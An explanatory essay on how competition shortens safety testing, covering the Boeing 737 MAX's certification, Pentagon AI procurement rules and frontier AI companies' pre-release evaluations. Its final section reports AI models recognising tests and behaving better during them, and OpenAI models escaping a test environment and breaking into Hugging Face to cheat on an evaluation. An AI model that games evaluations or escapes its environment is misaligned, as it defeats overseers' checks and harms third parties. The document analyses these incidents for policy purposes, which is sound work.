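In December 2010 Airbus launched the A320neo, a version of its small airliner with engines expected to use up to 15% less fuel. The next month James Albaugh, who ran Boeing's airliner division, told employees that Boeing would probably not put new engines on its own 737. He preferred to design a new aircraft for the end of the decade.

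In the spring of 2011, the head of American Airlines, which had bought only from Boeing for more than a decade, phoned Boeing's chief executive to say that it was about to order hundreds of Airbuses. By August, Boeing had launched a version of the 737 with new engines, later called the 737 MAX. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), by the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, describes these events and cites an outside estimate that new engines would cost about $3 billion, against $10 billion for a new aircraft. Boeing faced a real rival, and the effect of falling behind was visible in its order book.

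Boeing still needed a certificate from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), but the requirements are less strict for a revised aircraft than for a new one. Like a drug company with a surrogate endpoint, Boeing could qualify by an easier route. It applied to amend a certificate from 1967, listing 201 significant changes from the previous model. It also obtained an exception from a rule on crew alerts, after arguing that a modern alerting system would be impractical and too expensive to fit, though newly certified types had commonly carried such systems since 1982.

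Airlines also wanted to avoid retraining their pilots. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required simulator training for pilots moving from the older 737. Southwest had 200 firm orders and options on 191 more, so the discount would have totaled between $200 million and almost $400 million. By January 2020 the two crashes had cost Boeing nearly $19 billion. Even in purely financial terms, saving $400 million was not worth it for Boeing if it raised the chance of such a disaster by more than about two percentage points.

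### How MCAS grew

The new engines were larger, so Boeing mounted them further forward and higher on the wing. In some conditions this made the nose more likely to rise, which can lead to a stall, a sudden loss of lift. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal part of the tail. It relied on one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air.

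In a simulator test in 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and called the result "catastrophic". FAA guidance assumes that pilots will respond within four seconds. The House committee found no evidence that Boeing told the FAA about the result. In 2013 Boeing employees planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might mean more certification work and training.

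In March 2016 Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds and let it move the tail by up to 2.5 degrees at a time, up from 0.6. Boeing did not reassess the system afterwards or analyse the effects of one or more parts failing. According to the Indonesian investigation's conclusions, as quoted by AirInsight, Boeing had rated a wrong activation in normal flight as only a "Major" failure, which did not require a more rigorous analysis. The chief engineer who approved the redesign later told the committee that he hadn't known MCAS used a single sensor or could activate repeatedly. Hours after he approved it, Boeing asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The officials who agreed didn't know about the redesign.

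Airbus's lead explains why Boeing revised an old aircraft and why it wanted to avoid new training. It doesn't explain the missing analysis as well, because Boeing redesigned MCAS almost a year before the FAA certified the aircraft in March 2017 and probably had time to repeat the assessment. But a new assessment might have drawn attention to the system and led to a demand for simulator training.

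### Examiners on the company's payroll

The FAA lets some employees of aircraft makers check designs on its behalf. Boeing's representatives worked for the company whose aircraft they were examining, although, unlike New York's garages, they had no rival testers to undercut them. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of respondents reported undue pressure. One representative asked in 2015 whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. Another concern about faulty sensor data came up after a 2016 test flight, and Boeing colleagues dismissed it. The committee found no sign that the FAA heard about that concern.

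Insurance Journal (2020) reported that the FAA first reserved the right to review MCAS, then handed final approval back to Boeing late in the process. FAA engineers examined the system in detail only after the first crash.

Democratic staff wrote the House report in harsh language, but the Department of Transportation's inspector general confirmed much of it. The inspector general's report, *Weaknesses in FAA’s Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*, found that the FAA had not fully understood Boeing's safety assessments and that Boeing's representatives were not independent enough. It also found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process. An aircraft could therefore be certified with a fault that a single broken sensor would expose.

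### The crashes and the reform

On 29 October 2018 a sensor on Lion Air flight 610 gave false readings, and MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times before the aircraft hit the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019 the same kind of failure brought down Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 and killed 157.

The official Indonesian investigation, KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), blamed the first crash on Lion Air's maintenance, its pilots and an American parts supplier as well as MCAS, as Anchorage Daily News' *Indonesia’s devastating final report blames Boeing 737 MAX design, certification* (2019) recounts. The second crash is harder to blame on missing information because, as American investigators at the NTSB pointed out, Boeing had told airlines about MCAS four months earlier. The investigators also thought a bird had probably struck the sensor.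 Boeing had left the software dependent on that sensor, so warning the pilots was a poor substitute for fixing the software.

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about any system that can move the flight controls without a pilot's command. The FAA approves each manufacturer employee who acts on its behalf, and managers who put improper pressure on these employees risk fines. Before the FAA delegates decisions on new, critical features, it must check the assumptions about how pilots will react.

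The law also required modern crew alerts on airliners certified after December 2022. Boeing had two more versions of the MAX awaiting certification, and its chief executive suggested that it might cancel one of them. In December 2022, Congress exempted both on condition that Boeing make other safety improvements. The MAX had qualified for the easier examination under the rule on revised aircraft, and the inspector general still lists a recommendation to update that rule as open.

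HSToday reported that the FAA kept the compliance decisions on MCAS for itself when it cleared the MAX to fly again in November 2020. But staff of the Senate Commerce Committee, then under a Republican chairman, found that Boeing had inappropriately influenced the FAA's simulator tests of how fast pilots react to an MCAS failure.

### When a licence holds

Licensing works best when people agree on the test. A phase 3 drug trial measures whether treated patients did better than the control group, and a company can't easily dispute an unfavorable result. The FAA had no comparable test of how ordinary pilots would handle the 737 MAX's MCAS software and many alarms at once, so it relied on an assumption about how quickly they would react. Proposals to license AI models face the same problem because ordinary tests miss much of what a model does in use.

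The examiner also has to know enough to disagree with the applicant. Kelsey could see that Merrell's data were inadequate, while the FAA's engineers learned about MCAS mainly from what Boeing chose to tell them. Some delegation is unavoidable, because no agency can employ enough people who know every aircraft as well as its maker does. Delegation is safest for routine parts and most dangerous for new ones, which even the maker may not fully understand.

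Refusing a licence is easier before customers depend on the product. By the time the FAA certified the 737 MAX, Boeing had more than 3,600 orders, and rejecting the design would have disrupted airlines around the world. When a drug with accelerated approval fails its confirmatory trial, the FDA has to take it away from patients who already use it, which helps explain why Makena stayed on sale for years after its trial failed.

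Finally, companies must be unable to avoid a strict regulator by selling elsewhere. Thalidomide's makers could sell it in dozens of other countries while Kelsey was asking questions, so her refusal protected almost only Americans. Aircraft makers find it harder to avoid a regulator, because airliners cross borders and each country decides what may fly there. In March 2019, China, the European Union and Canada grounded the MAX before the FAA did. Until then, most countries had relied heavily on the American certificate, so one weak examination was enough to put the aircraft into service almost everywhere.

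## How do armed forces test AI models they must field within thirty days?

The Pentagon decides what a weapon must do, pays for it, tests it and judges the result, with no outside agency to satisfy as there is for an airliner. It has often bought weapons before fully testing them. In 2004 it began installing interceptors for long-range missiles in Alaska, although the operational version had not yet hit a target in a test. The interceptor failed to launch in the next two tests and first hit a target in 2006. Lockheed Martin had delivered almost 1,000 F-35 fighters by the time the Pentagon approved full-rate production in 2024.

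Rushing development has not always saved time. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment, describes THAAD, a missile defence system that the Pentagon ordered in 1992. The system failed tests for years. In a report to Congress, its maker, Lockheed, blamed rushed development and poor quality control. The first system entered service in 2008.

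Congress created the independent Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983. The president nominates the director and the Senate confirms the choice, according to MeriTalk's *DoD Downsizing Operational Test and Evaluation Office*, so the director doesn't owe the job to the people running a weapon programme. The office oversees tests in which ordinary troops use a weapon under realistic combat conditions. POGO's *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk* explains that these tests show whether a weapon is useful in a fight, not just whether it meets its specifications.

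The office can report a weapon's faults to the defense secretary and to Congress, and a major programme can't go into full-rate production until the office has reported. But it can't veto a purchase, and a programme can keep buying at a supposedly low rate while the tests continue, which is how so many F-35s left the factory before the tests ended.

Long testing can be a waste too. Steckler's example is the Fire Scout, an unmanned helicopter that first flew in 2013, a year after the Navy ordered it. The Navy did not clear it for operations until 2019, grounded it for months after accidents in 2020, and decided to get rid of it in 2024.

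### Testing the crew as well as the machine

The Patriot air defence system had undergone decades of testing when American batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq in 2003, killing three aircrew. Kane and Chaudhry recount that the batteries ran in a largely automatic mode, which had led operators to trust whatever appeared on their screens. A Defense Science Board task force later found that operators had no way to question the sensor data once the system's built-in assumptions stopped holding.

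In 1988 the crew of the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. *AI on the Frontline* (Kreps, 2025) reports that investigators concluded the ship's combat system had worked as designed, but its operators had misread ambiguous signals under stress.

More tests of the machines alone would probably not have prevented either disaster. Testers also have to watch people use a system under pressure, including when it is wrong. This matters even more with a language model, because it can present a mistake in fluent prose with exact coordinates.

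### Thirty days from public release

In a Department of War memorandum of January 2026, Hegseth wrote that military AI would be a race for the foreseeable future and "therefore speed wins". He made delivery within 30 days a main criterion for buying AI models, which change every few months, and told officials to report monthly on how fast they deploy AI in the department's priority projects. Future funding would depend mainly on how much people use the systems and how the systems affect missions. He also asked for a benchmark of "model objectivity", out of concern about ideological tuning, but set no minimum accuracy that a model must reach before troops use it.

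He also created a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly and can waive any requirement that isn't in a statute. The board can't waive the combat tests that Congress requires for major weapons. But a chatbot subscription is not a major weapon programme, so the board can probably waive most of the testing rules that apply to it. The procurement scholar Jessica Tillipman told WashingtonExec (2026) that the strategy doesn't mention any compensating controls for when the board grants a waiver.

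A serious argument for fielding models quickly is that delay doesn't protect troops from imperfect AI. If a better model appears every three months and approval takes six, troops will always use a model that is two generations old. That model will also have faults, some of which newer models may have fixed.

It may not even stop them from using new AI. Kreps describes "shadow" adoption, in which units pick up commercial tools that nobody has checked because the official ones arrive late or don't work as well. Ukrainian soldiers coordinated through WhatsApp and Telegram until the government, fearing Russian spying, banned Telegram on official devices in 2024. An approved model with some known faults could be safer than an unapproved one on a soldier's own phone.

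Delay clearly leads to deaths in Ukraine, and Steckler reports that the country cut the testing and approval of unmanned systems from one or two years to as little as two weeks. A soldier told him, "If something goes bad, we simply stop using it." This policy is sensible for a cheap drone with a human pilot, because the pilot can see it miss or crash. It works less well for a model that picks targets, because a wrong target may look exactly like a right one on the screen.

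In *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026), an American official estimated that work taking four hours on government systems took 20 minutes with a paid AI subscription at home. The official attributed the difference to features missing from the military's platform, which couldn't run agents the official had built or work inside an email inbox. Installing each new model within 30 days would not fix either problem.

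### What the June memorandum adds

President Trump's NSPM-11 of June 2026 gives testing more weight. Its four "pillars" are adoption, adaptation, assurance and accountability. Under assurance, agencies must make sure that AI is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. A reliable system performs as required under given conditions, and a robust one also copes outside its intended conditions. By these definitions, the Patriot missile system was arguably reliable in 2003 but not robust.

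The memorandum required the secretary of war, acting through the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), and the director of national intelligence to submit standard methods for testing AI within 120 days, by 3 October. It also called for plans for an AI test range, if Congress provides the money. Kane and Chaudhry object that the memorandum named no office to take charge of assurance and directed no funding to it. The memorandum tells agencies to deploy new models "without delay". The one-month limit that Kane and Chaudhry attribute to it comes from Hegseth, who set the limit at 30 days.

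One clause bars companies from making material changes to a model that the forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. Its main aim was probably to stop suppliers from switching a system off, but it could also help testers, because it means the version in use should be the one that somebody tested. The clause is hard to reconcile with rapid updates, because examining every change slows them down and automatic approval would offer no protection.

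In *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* (2026), Vinh Nguyen and Michael Horowitz both give the memo some credit. Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief responsible AI officer, thinks it requires both speed and safeguards. He also points out that it moves testing into the national security agencies, whereas the Biden administration relied on voluntary tests through a civilian standards body. Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, thinks the memo continues more of Biden's policy than the rhetoric suggests, but he sees a gap between what the administration says and what people believe it will do.

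### Fewer testers

By then the independent test office had lost many of its staff. Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) reported that Hegseth ordered a cut from 94 staff to 46. In the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), he said a review had found redundant and non-essential functions in the office that hindered rapid deployment of weapons.

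Steckler puts the cut at nearly 74%, and the difference probably depends on which staff are counted and when. *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, lists the office's authorised civilian posts. Their total fell by about two-thirds, from 89 in May 2025 to 30 in June 2025, and was back up to 45 in January 2026.

It also oversees fewer programmes, 173 in 2025, down from 265 in 2024, for several reasons. Staff told GAO that they each had to cover more programmes, or programmes in fields they didn't know, and that this raised the risk of weapons reaching troops with unrecorded shortcomings. These are the views of people whose office had just shrunk, but GAO also concluded that the cuts limit how broadly and deeply the office can oversee testing.

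The office had mostly dealt with ships, aircraft and missiles, and Kane and Chaudhry say it hasn't adapted its methods to general-purpose models. In practice, the job has fallen to a small Responsible AI team elsewhere in the Pentagon, which began writing clearer test procedures in spring 2026 and then lost staff to a buyout programme and an order to return to the office.

That leaves the department relying heavily on benchmarks that the suppliers provide. Even an honest supplier's results may not help much, because benchmarks mostly reflect commercial work such as coding and summarising, as CSIS's *The Pentagon’s AI Problem Isn’t Algorithms, It’s Evaluation* points out, while a military staff has to deal with an enemy who hides what it is doing. The department's own test manual requires test data that are independent of the contractor's training data, according to Courtney's *The AI Acquisition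 Nexus* (2026), so somebody has to collect and label those data.

In its defence law for fiscal year 2026, Congress ordered the Pentagon to set up a committee on the future of AI and a task force on AI sandboxes by 1 April 2026, and a team to assess AI models by 1 June. In August, Kane and Chaudhry wrote that the department had set up none of them.

Even if the team keeps to its schedule, its standard method for assessing models isn't due until June 2027, and the department has until January 2028 to assess its major AI systems (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026, *The NDAA*). A system counts as major only if at least 500 people in the department use it each year. Basumallik and colleagues worry that some of the most powerful systems may have fewer users than that, and it isn't clear which standards would apply to them.

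### How long it takes in practice

So far, the 30-day rule has not led to 30-day deployments on the military's main platform for unclassified work, GenAI.mil. Work on a military version of ChatGPT began in February 2026. In June an OpenAI official expected it to launch in early July, but it launched on 31 August. It ran GPT-5.4, which other federal workers could already use in June, according to Nextgov's *OpenAI’s ChatGPT to debut on GenAI.mil in ‘early July’* (2026). DefenseScoop's *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (2026) reported that by then OpenAI had a newer model, GPT-5.6, which it promised to add soon.

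Much of that time went into security. A former defence official told Tucker that one agency builds the separate computing environment while the NSA looks for ways an attacker could get in or the model could get out. The Pentagon calls the final permission an authority to operate, and Courtney says the armed services routinely take three to six months or longer to grant one. Kane and Chaudhry cite a survey from mid-2026 in which no decision-maker reported less than six months.

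The security review protects the network but doesn't show whether the model gives good answers. A model could pass it and still make up much of an intelligence summary. That risk may be tolerable on GenAI.mil, where people mostly write and search documents and officials say they don't want to use the models for combat.

The risks are greater with Maven, the Pentagon's system for finding and ranking targets. Maven relied for years on computer vision, software that recognises objects in images, and recently added frontier models. Steckler cites an official's estimate that computer vision raised the number of targets Maven could process each day from under 100 to 1,000, and that Anthropic's model Claude raised it to 5,000. Spending ten minutes on each of those 5,000 targets would take about 70 people working twelve-hour shifts.

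The latest public accuracy figures for Maven are from 2024. In evaluations by the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, it identified objects correctly 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. Those figures are too old to describe today's Maven and predate its use of frontier models in the war with Iran. Kane and Chaudhry say nobody outside the programme knows whether the gap has since closed.

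The Pentagon has since replaced Claude in Maven, after Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research, told reporters in September that the change had gone well. He said users preferred the newer ChatGPT to Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster than either. Neither user preference nor speed shows which model makes the fewest mistakes about what is inside a building.

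In the same war, an American strike on an Iranian school killed 156 people, 120 of them children. Kane and Chaudhry say the evidence so far points to outdated intelligence and disconnected databases, not to an AI error. Testing the model alone would have missed that kind of fault, because even a perfect model can't correct outdated information if nothing in its inputs shows that it is outdated.

### What a month of testing can show

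Testers can learn quite a lot about a model in a month. Over several weeks, the US Army War College gave ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok the oral exam that it gives senior officers. Panels of military and civilian teachers questioned the four commercial models, and no examiner failed any of them. The models are clearly good at answering questions about strategy. But because all four passed, the exam can't help a buyer choose between them, and the examiners didn't try to deceive the models as an enemy would.

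Testers can also measure common errors in a fixed task. If a model handles 3,000 randomly chosen cases without a mistake, they can be about 95% sure that its error rate is below 1 in 1,000. At ten minutes a case, checking the answers takes 500 hours, which three or four people can do in a month. To show that the rate is below 1 in 100,000, they would need 300,000 cases and more than 300 people to check them in the same time. An error rate of 1 in 1,000 is probably good enough for paperwork, but it could mean five mistakes a day in a system that processes 5,000 targets daily.

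These calculations assume that the test cases resemble the real ones, which is hard to ensure in a war. Steckler writes that the Pentagon fielded Switchblade drones relatively quickly under its Replicator programme, but that limited initial testing had left them unprepared for the jamming in Ukraine. A month is also too short to see how people's habits change. An analyst who checks everything in the first week may check very little after six months if the model has nearly always been right.

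Much of the work can be done before a new model comes out. A few hundred labelled images would be enough to show whether Maven still trailed human analysts by anything like 24 percentage points. If the Pentagon kept such a set secret and up to date, with the analysts' scores on file, it could repeat the comparison for every new model within days. It could do the same with a standard set of attempts to trick a model. Preparing the test takes longest, and the armed services duplicate much of that work. Courtney explains that each service sets its own standard of evidence and labels data in its own way, so the Navy has to test a model from scratch even if it has passed the Air Force's tests.

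A 30-day deadline could be reasonable for a department that has good tests ready and enough people to run them. Kane and Chaudhry propose a similar approach, with provisional security approval as the default for models that change quickly. They would keep a separate check on whether a model does its job, and nobody could waive that check to save time. A model that had never matched human analysts would not be used for targeting, however quickly it had passed the security review.

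### How much does a delay cost?

Hegseth's claim that slowness is the greater risk depends on how much American forces would lose by getting a model a few months late. Neither memorandum publicly estimates that loss, though both have classified annexes. In NSPM-11, Trump wrote that competitors use AI "with little regard for appropriate human oversight", but he didn't name a country or a system.

American planners worry most about China. Steckler cites reports that it trains soldiers in "counter-AI warfare", which includes corrupting an enemy's data and exploiting weaknesses in its algorithms. If the reports are right, fielding a model that nobody has tested against deception would help China, however new the model is. China's generals may also decide that waiting is too risky, especially if they have read Hegseth's memorandum. Scharre's security dilemma would then apply to testing, with each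 side rushing because the other is.

Having the newest model may also matter less than Hegseth suggests. Testing is only one of the eight barriers to military AI that Steckler lists. Others include technical limits, a weak industrial base, an entrenched culture and the difficulty of training units to use new systems. If a unit needs half a year to learn how to use a model, receiving it two months earlier may help little. Maven greatly sped up American strikes on Iran, but Steckler doubts that this produced strategic success.

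He sees testing as an obstacle. It accounts for about 21% of the cost of developing a fixed-wing aircraft, according to a RAND report he cites, and he wants the Pentagon to modernise it. But he warns against cutting it drastically, partly because soldiers don't use systems they don't trust. In 2024, while the US Navy was fighting the Houthis off Yemen, the captain of one of its warships delayed installing an AI software update because of uncertainty about using the system in combat.

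Steckler also argues against waiting too long, because in a war with China the armed forces might not have time to change their training, supply lines and ways of fighting, even though political resistance would disappear and money would be plentiful. That is a good reason to start using AI now in exercises, where mistakes do little harm and testers can watch how crews use it.

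## What happens to safety testing at AI companies when a competitor releases first?

Most adopters, including an army that has 30 days to field a new model, depend heavily on the tests the model's developer ran before release. Outside the few areas that laws cover, the developer decides how long to test, and it may lose sales if testing takes too long.

### What testers do before a release

Large AI companies publish safety frameworks, their own rules on the tests and safeguards a model needs before further development or release. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates frontier models, compares these frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Companies typically say when and how often they will test, and under what conditions they would halt development. They also intend to test each model at its full ability, because a tester with clumsy prompts or poor tools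 may wrongly conclude that a model can't do something.

Capability tests show whether a model could do serious harm. Testers might ask it to break into a computer network built for the test. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, GPT-6 Astra was the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level in cybersecurity. With the right tools, it can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, a model at the lower "High" level needs safeguards before release, and one at the Critical level also needs them during development.

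In misuse tests, people or programs acting as attackers try to get past the safeguards. Engineers fix the weak points, and the attackers try again. Alignment tests cover how the model behaves when nobody is trying to misuse it. Testers give it long tasks and check whether it lies about its work or goes beyond its instructions.

Outside groups then repeat some of these tests or add their own. The company writes up the results, and someone decides whether to release the model. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards. The company's leaders, who are also responsible for its sales, accept or reject the recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions.

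A company can speed up parts of this work by spending more.

| Step | What more staff or computers can speed up | What still takes time |
|---|---|---|
| **Capability tests** | Running thousands of tasks at once | Tasks that last for days, and inventing harder ones |
| **Misuse tests** | Automated attacks | Each round of repairs and new attacks |
| **Alignment tests** | Simulated situations, and searching records for bad behaviour | Watching people use the model for weeks |
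| **Outside testers** | Having several groups work in parallel | Agreeing on access, and getting to know the model |
| **Report and decision** | Drafting | Reading the evidence and arguing about it |

Suppose an evaluation takes ten weeks, and four of those weeks consist of steps that must be done in order. Ten times the staff and computers would cut the other six weeks to about four days, but the whole evaluation would still take more than four and a half weeks. If the company can trail its rivals by only two weeks, no amount of spending will make the evaluation short enough, and the company has to drop some of the steps that must be done in order.

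Testing also takes longest when it finds serious faults, because each one requires a repair and another round of tests. The pressure to meet a deadline is therefore greatest just after testers have found a reason to delay the release.

### Months, then days

Before OpenAI launched GPT-4o in 2024, more than 100 outside testers had access to versions of the model for several months. The testers came from 29 countries and together spoke 45 languages, according to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*.

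In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups only days to test its newest models. The company had spent six months testing GPT-4, and one tester said that some of that model's dangerous abilities were discovered only after two months. The newspaper's sources blamed competition for the shorter testing. OpenAI said that it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them. Both explanations could be true, since automation speeds up many tests but might miss dangers that take a person two months to notice.

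Some things have improved in the more than a year and a half since then. In November 2026 OpenAI began a pilot in which four outside groups, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, work inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out rules for disputes, conflicts of interest and the publication of findings. Assessors already inside the company when a model is ready don't have to spend the last days before launch arranging access.

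Companies also release models faster than they used to. Gangwar's *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (2026) describes OpenAI's schedule that September: GPT-6 Astra early in the month, two more GPT-6 models a couple of weeks later, and another version of Astra due in October. A company can test several models at once, so releasing them a month apart doesn't limit it to a month of testing for each. But when progress is faster, each week of testing puts a company further behind its competitors. In November, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as quickly as the year before. If its competitors have sped up as much, three months of testing now puts a company as far behind as six months did then.

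### Before the rival's release, or after it?

*Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026) models two firms that each decide when to release an AI system. Each system gets better and safer over time, but at a slowing rate, and the firm that releases first takes the larger share of the market.

Suppose a model closes the gap to perfect quality at a continuous rate of 100% a year, so that it reaches 63% after one year and 86% after two. Suppose also that money loses value at 10% a year, and that the first firm to release gets 60% of the market and the second gets 40%. A firm without a rival would release after 29 months, at 91% of full quality. With a rival, the first release comes after about nine months, at 51%, so competition for the larger share cuts development time by more than two-thirds.

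Qi concludes that both firms release at that moment, but the paper's formulas imply otherwise. If both released a half-finished model in month nine, they would split the market equally, and either could earn 20% more by waiting until month 29 and accepting 40% of the market. So one firm should rush, while the other, having lost the race, should take as long as it would without a rival.

In practice, the pressure on a company continues after a rival releases first, because customers keep leaving for as long as the company has nothing better to offer. The model counts only the order of release, so it is too optimistic in implying that a rival's release relieves the pressure and that the dangerous period is the months before it. Qi mentions that in December 2025 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, declared an internal "Code Red" after Google's Gemini overtook ChatGPT on important benchmarks. OpenAI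 moved resources from planned products to its response. This is good evidence that a competitor's release makes a company hurry, but it doesn't show that OpenAI tested any less.

### Late reports and early versions

A company can publish its safety test results after a release without delaying the release, so the report is easy to neglect. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published the first account of its safety tests about three weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 that April without a safety report, on the grounds that it was not a frontier model. Anyone who adopted Gemini 2.5 Pro within a month of its release would have had little or no time to read the report first, and adopters of GPT-4.1 had no report to read.

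Outside reviews come even later. In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's 11 February report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. In May, METR (2026) published a review of a broader Anthropic risk report, also from February, and found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion about the danger of AI automating AI research. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version of each report, so the reviews did some good, but they could not affect decisions adopters had already made.

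Competition also limits what reviewers may publish. Anthropic gave METR extensive private data for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), then removed from the public text most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to keep out information that could speed up other developers. That may well be good for safety if it slows the race, but readers have to take METR's word for much of the argument, though METR was able to say where Anthropic had removed something important.

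Testers often examine a different version of a model from the one that goes on sale. Outside testers saw GPT-4o at several stages of training. The Financial Times reported the same practice in 2025, and OpenAI told the newspaper that the versions tested were basically identical to the final ones. A developer has to stop improving a model before it can test the exact version it will sell, and each week without improvement gives a close rival time to catch up.

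Testing early versions of a model gives engineers time to fix what testers find, but problems introduced later can be missed if nobody tests again. *Chunky Post-Training* describes unintended habits that arise in stages of training an early version hasn't been through. A company can repeat its automated tests on the final model overnight, but it can't repeat several months of work by a hundred people. The findings that depend most on human imagination are therefore the most likely to describe a model slightly different from the final one.

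### Rules with an exception for rivals

In its April 2025 framework, OpenAI wrote that it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the danger had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and keep its own safeguards stricter than its rival's. Fortune (2025) reported that the provision drew criticism.

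The clause makes some sense, because refusing to give a dangerous answer prevents less harm if anyone can already get it from a rival's model. The promise to stay ahead of the rival on safety also keeps two companies with this clause from repeatedly lowering their standards in response to each other. But if every careful company adopted it, their standards could all end up only a little above those of the least careful developer in the world.

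By August 2026 OpenAI was changing its rules for a different reason. It considered its original framework, written mostly in December 2023, obsolete for systems that can hack on their own, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. It set new requirements for safe development that get stricter as the risk rises.

In February 2026, Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped its commitment to pause training or delay releases when its safety measures lagged behind its models' abilities. Qi quotes the company's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, who said it "wouldn't actually help anyone" for Anthropic to stop if its rivals carried on.

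Kaplan's claim about how rivals behave is stronger than models of AI races support. In Gan's model, a lab that nearly halts its capability research alone still achieves roughly a quarter of what a rule binding every lab would, though if the prize were smaller, its rivals might speed up instead. Kaplan was right that acting alone is a poor substitute for such a rule, but it can still help a good deal.

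Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, defended the revision in October, after the AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin listed it among the company's failings. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints the exchange and summarises his defence as a need for flexibility. Amodei also said, more broadly, that Anthropic's strategy is to push other companies to build AI responsibly by showing that it can be done, and that he has learned this works much better when Anthropic is at the front of the field.

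A company plausibly has to keep up with its competitors to influence them, since few would copy a company that is losing. The same reasoning underlies what Tan calls the saviour premium, in which a company that considers itself safer than its rivals has an extra reason not to fall behind them. Any developer could use this argument, and it sets no limit on how much testing a company may give up to stay ahead.

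### Why a week of testing reveals less than it did

Even a company that never shortened its tests would learn less from them now, partly because models have become too capable for the tasks. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 before release on 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to quickly find an upper limit on the model's abilities. Mythos 5 solved some tasks that no public model METR had tested could solve, and METR could not establish a limit. METR still thought the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, but it based that view partly on past trends and a little information from Anthropic. A longer test with the same tasks would not have helped much, because METR needed harder tasks, which take time to build.

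The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) explains that Anthropic's best task-based tests of whether AI can automate AI research no longer separate one strong model from another. The company still rated the danger of such automation as low, but the blogger thought it did so with noticeably less conviction.

Models can also sometimes tell that they are being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. If a model misbehaves in 5% of real tasks, but recognises four out of five tests and behaves perfectly in those, testers will measure a rate of 1%. Running the same tests for another month would make that estimate more precise, but would not bring it closer to 5%.

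Skipping a test is also easier to justify when the model can recognise it. The insurer's half-year test had to catch at least 40% of faults to be worth the wait. If the model recognises the test half the time and hides the fault whenever it does, a test that would otherwise catch 60% of faults catches only 30%, and the insurer would do better to adopt at once.

Developers know that models can recognise when they are being tested. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI replayed real conversations, which makes a test harder to spot. In March, METR warned that evaluation awareness might have weakened Anthropic's alignment tests of Opus 4.6. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes. No one has a reliable way to measure it, because a model that hides its behaviour in tests may also hide that it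 has recognised the test.

### Models at work before their release

Pre-deployment evaluation made the most sense when models did little before customers got them. Developers now use their newest models for their own research, often for months before release. According to Anthropic's August report, the company's most capable model in mid-July was one it used only internally. Tests that finish the day before public release are too late to prevent problems during this internal use.

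*'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) recounts how OpenAI models escaped a test environment in 2026 and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to cheat on an internal evaluation. OpenAI had deliberately left its safeguards off for the test, and its monitoring failed to flag what the models were doing. The same year, Anthropic's Claude models hacked three companies during tests that lacked the monitoring Anthropic uses on its public versions.

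Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, told reporters that models inside the labs have not necessarily gone through much safety testing, and that published evaluations may not represent how companies use the models. He didn't tie this to a particular case. Testers also have a legitimate reason to leave safeguards off when measuring a model's full capabilities, since they learn little about how well it can hack if it refuses to try.

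Companies have begun to test earlier. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes separate checks for research, internal use and public release, with alignment tests as early as the internal stage. Anthropic's August report describes a review before internal use. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR a month of access to assess the danger that AI agents working inside the companies might escape control. Because all four took part, the arrangement puts equal pressure on each.

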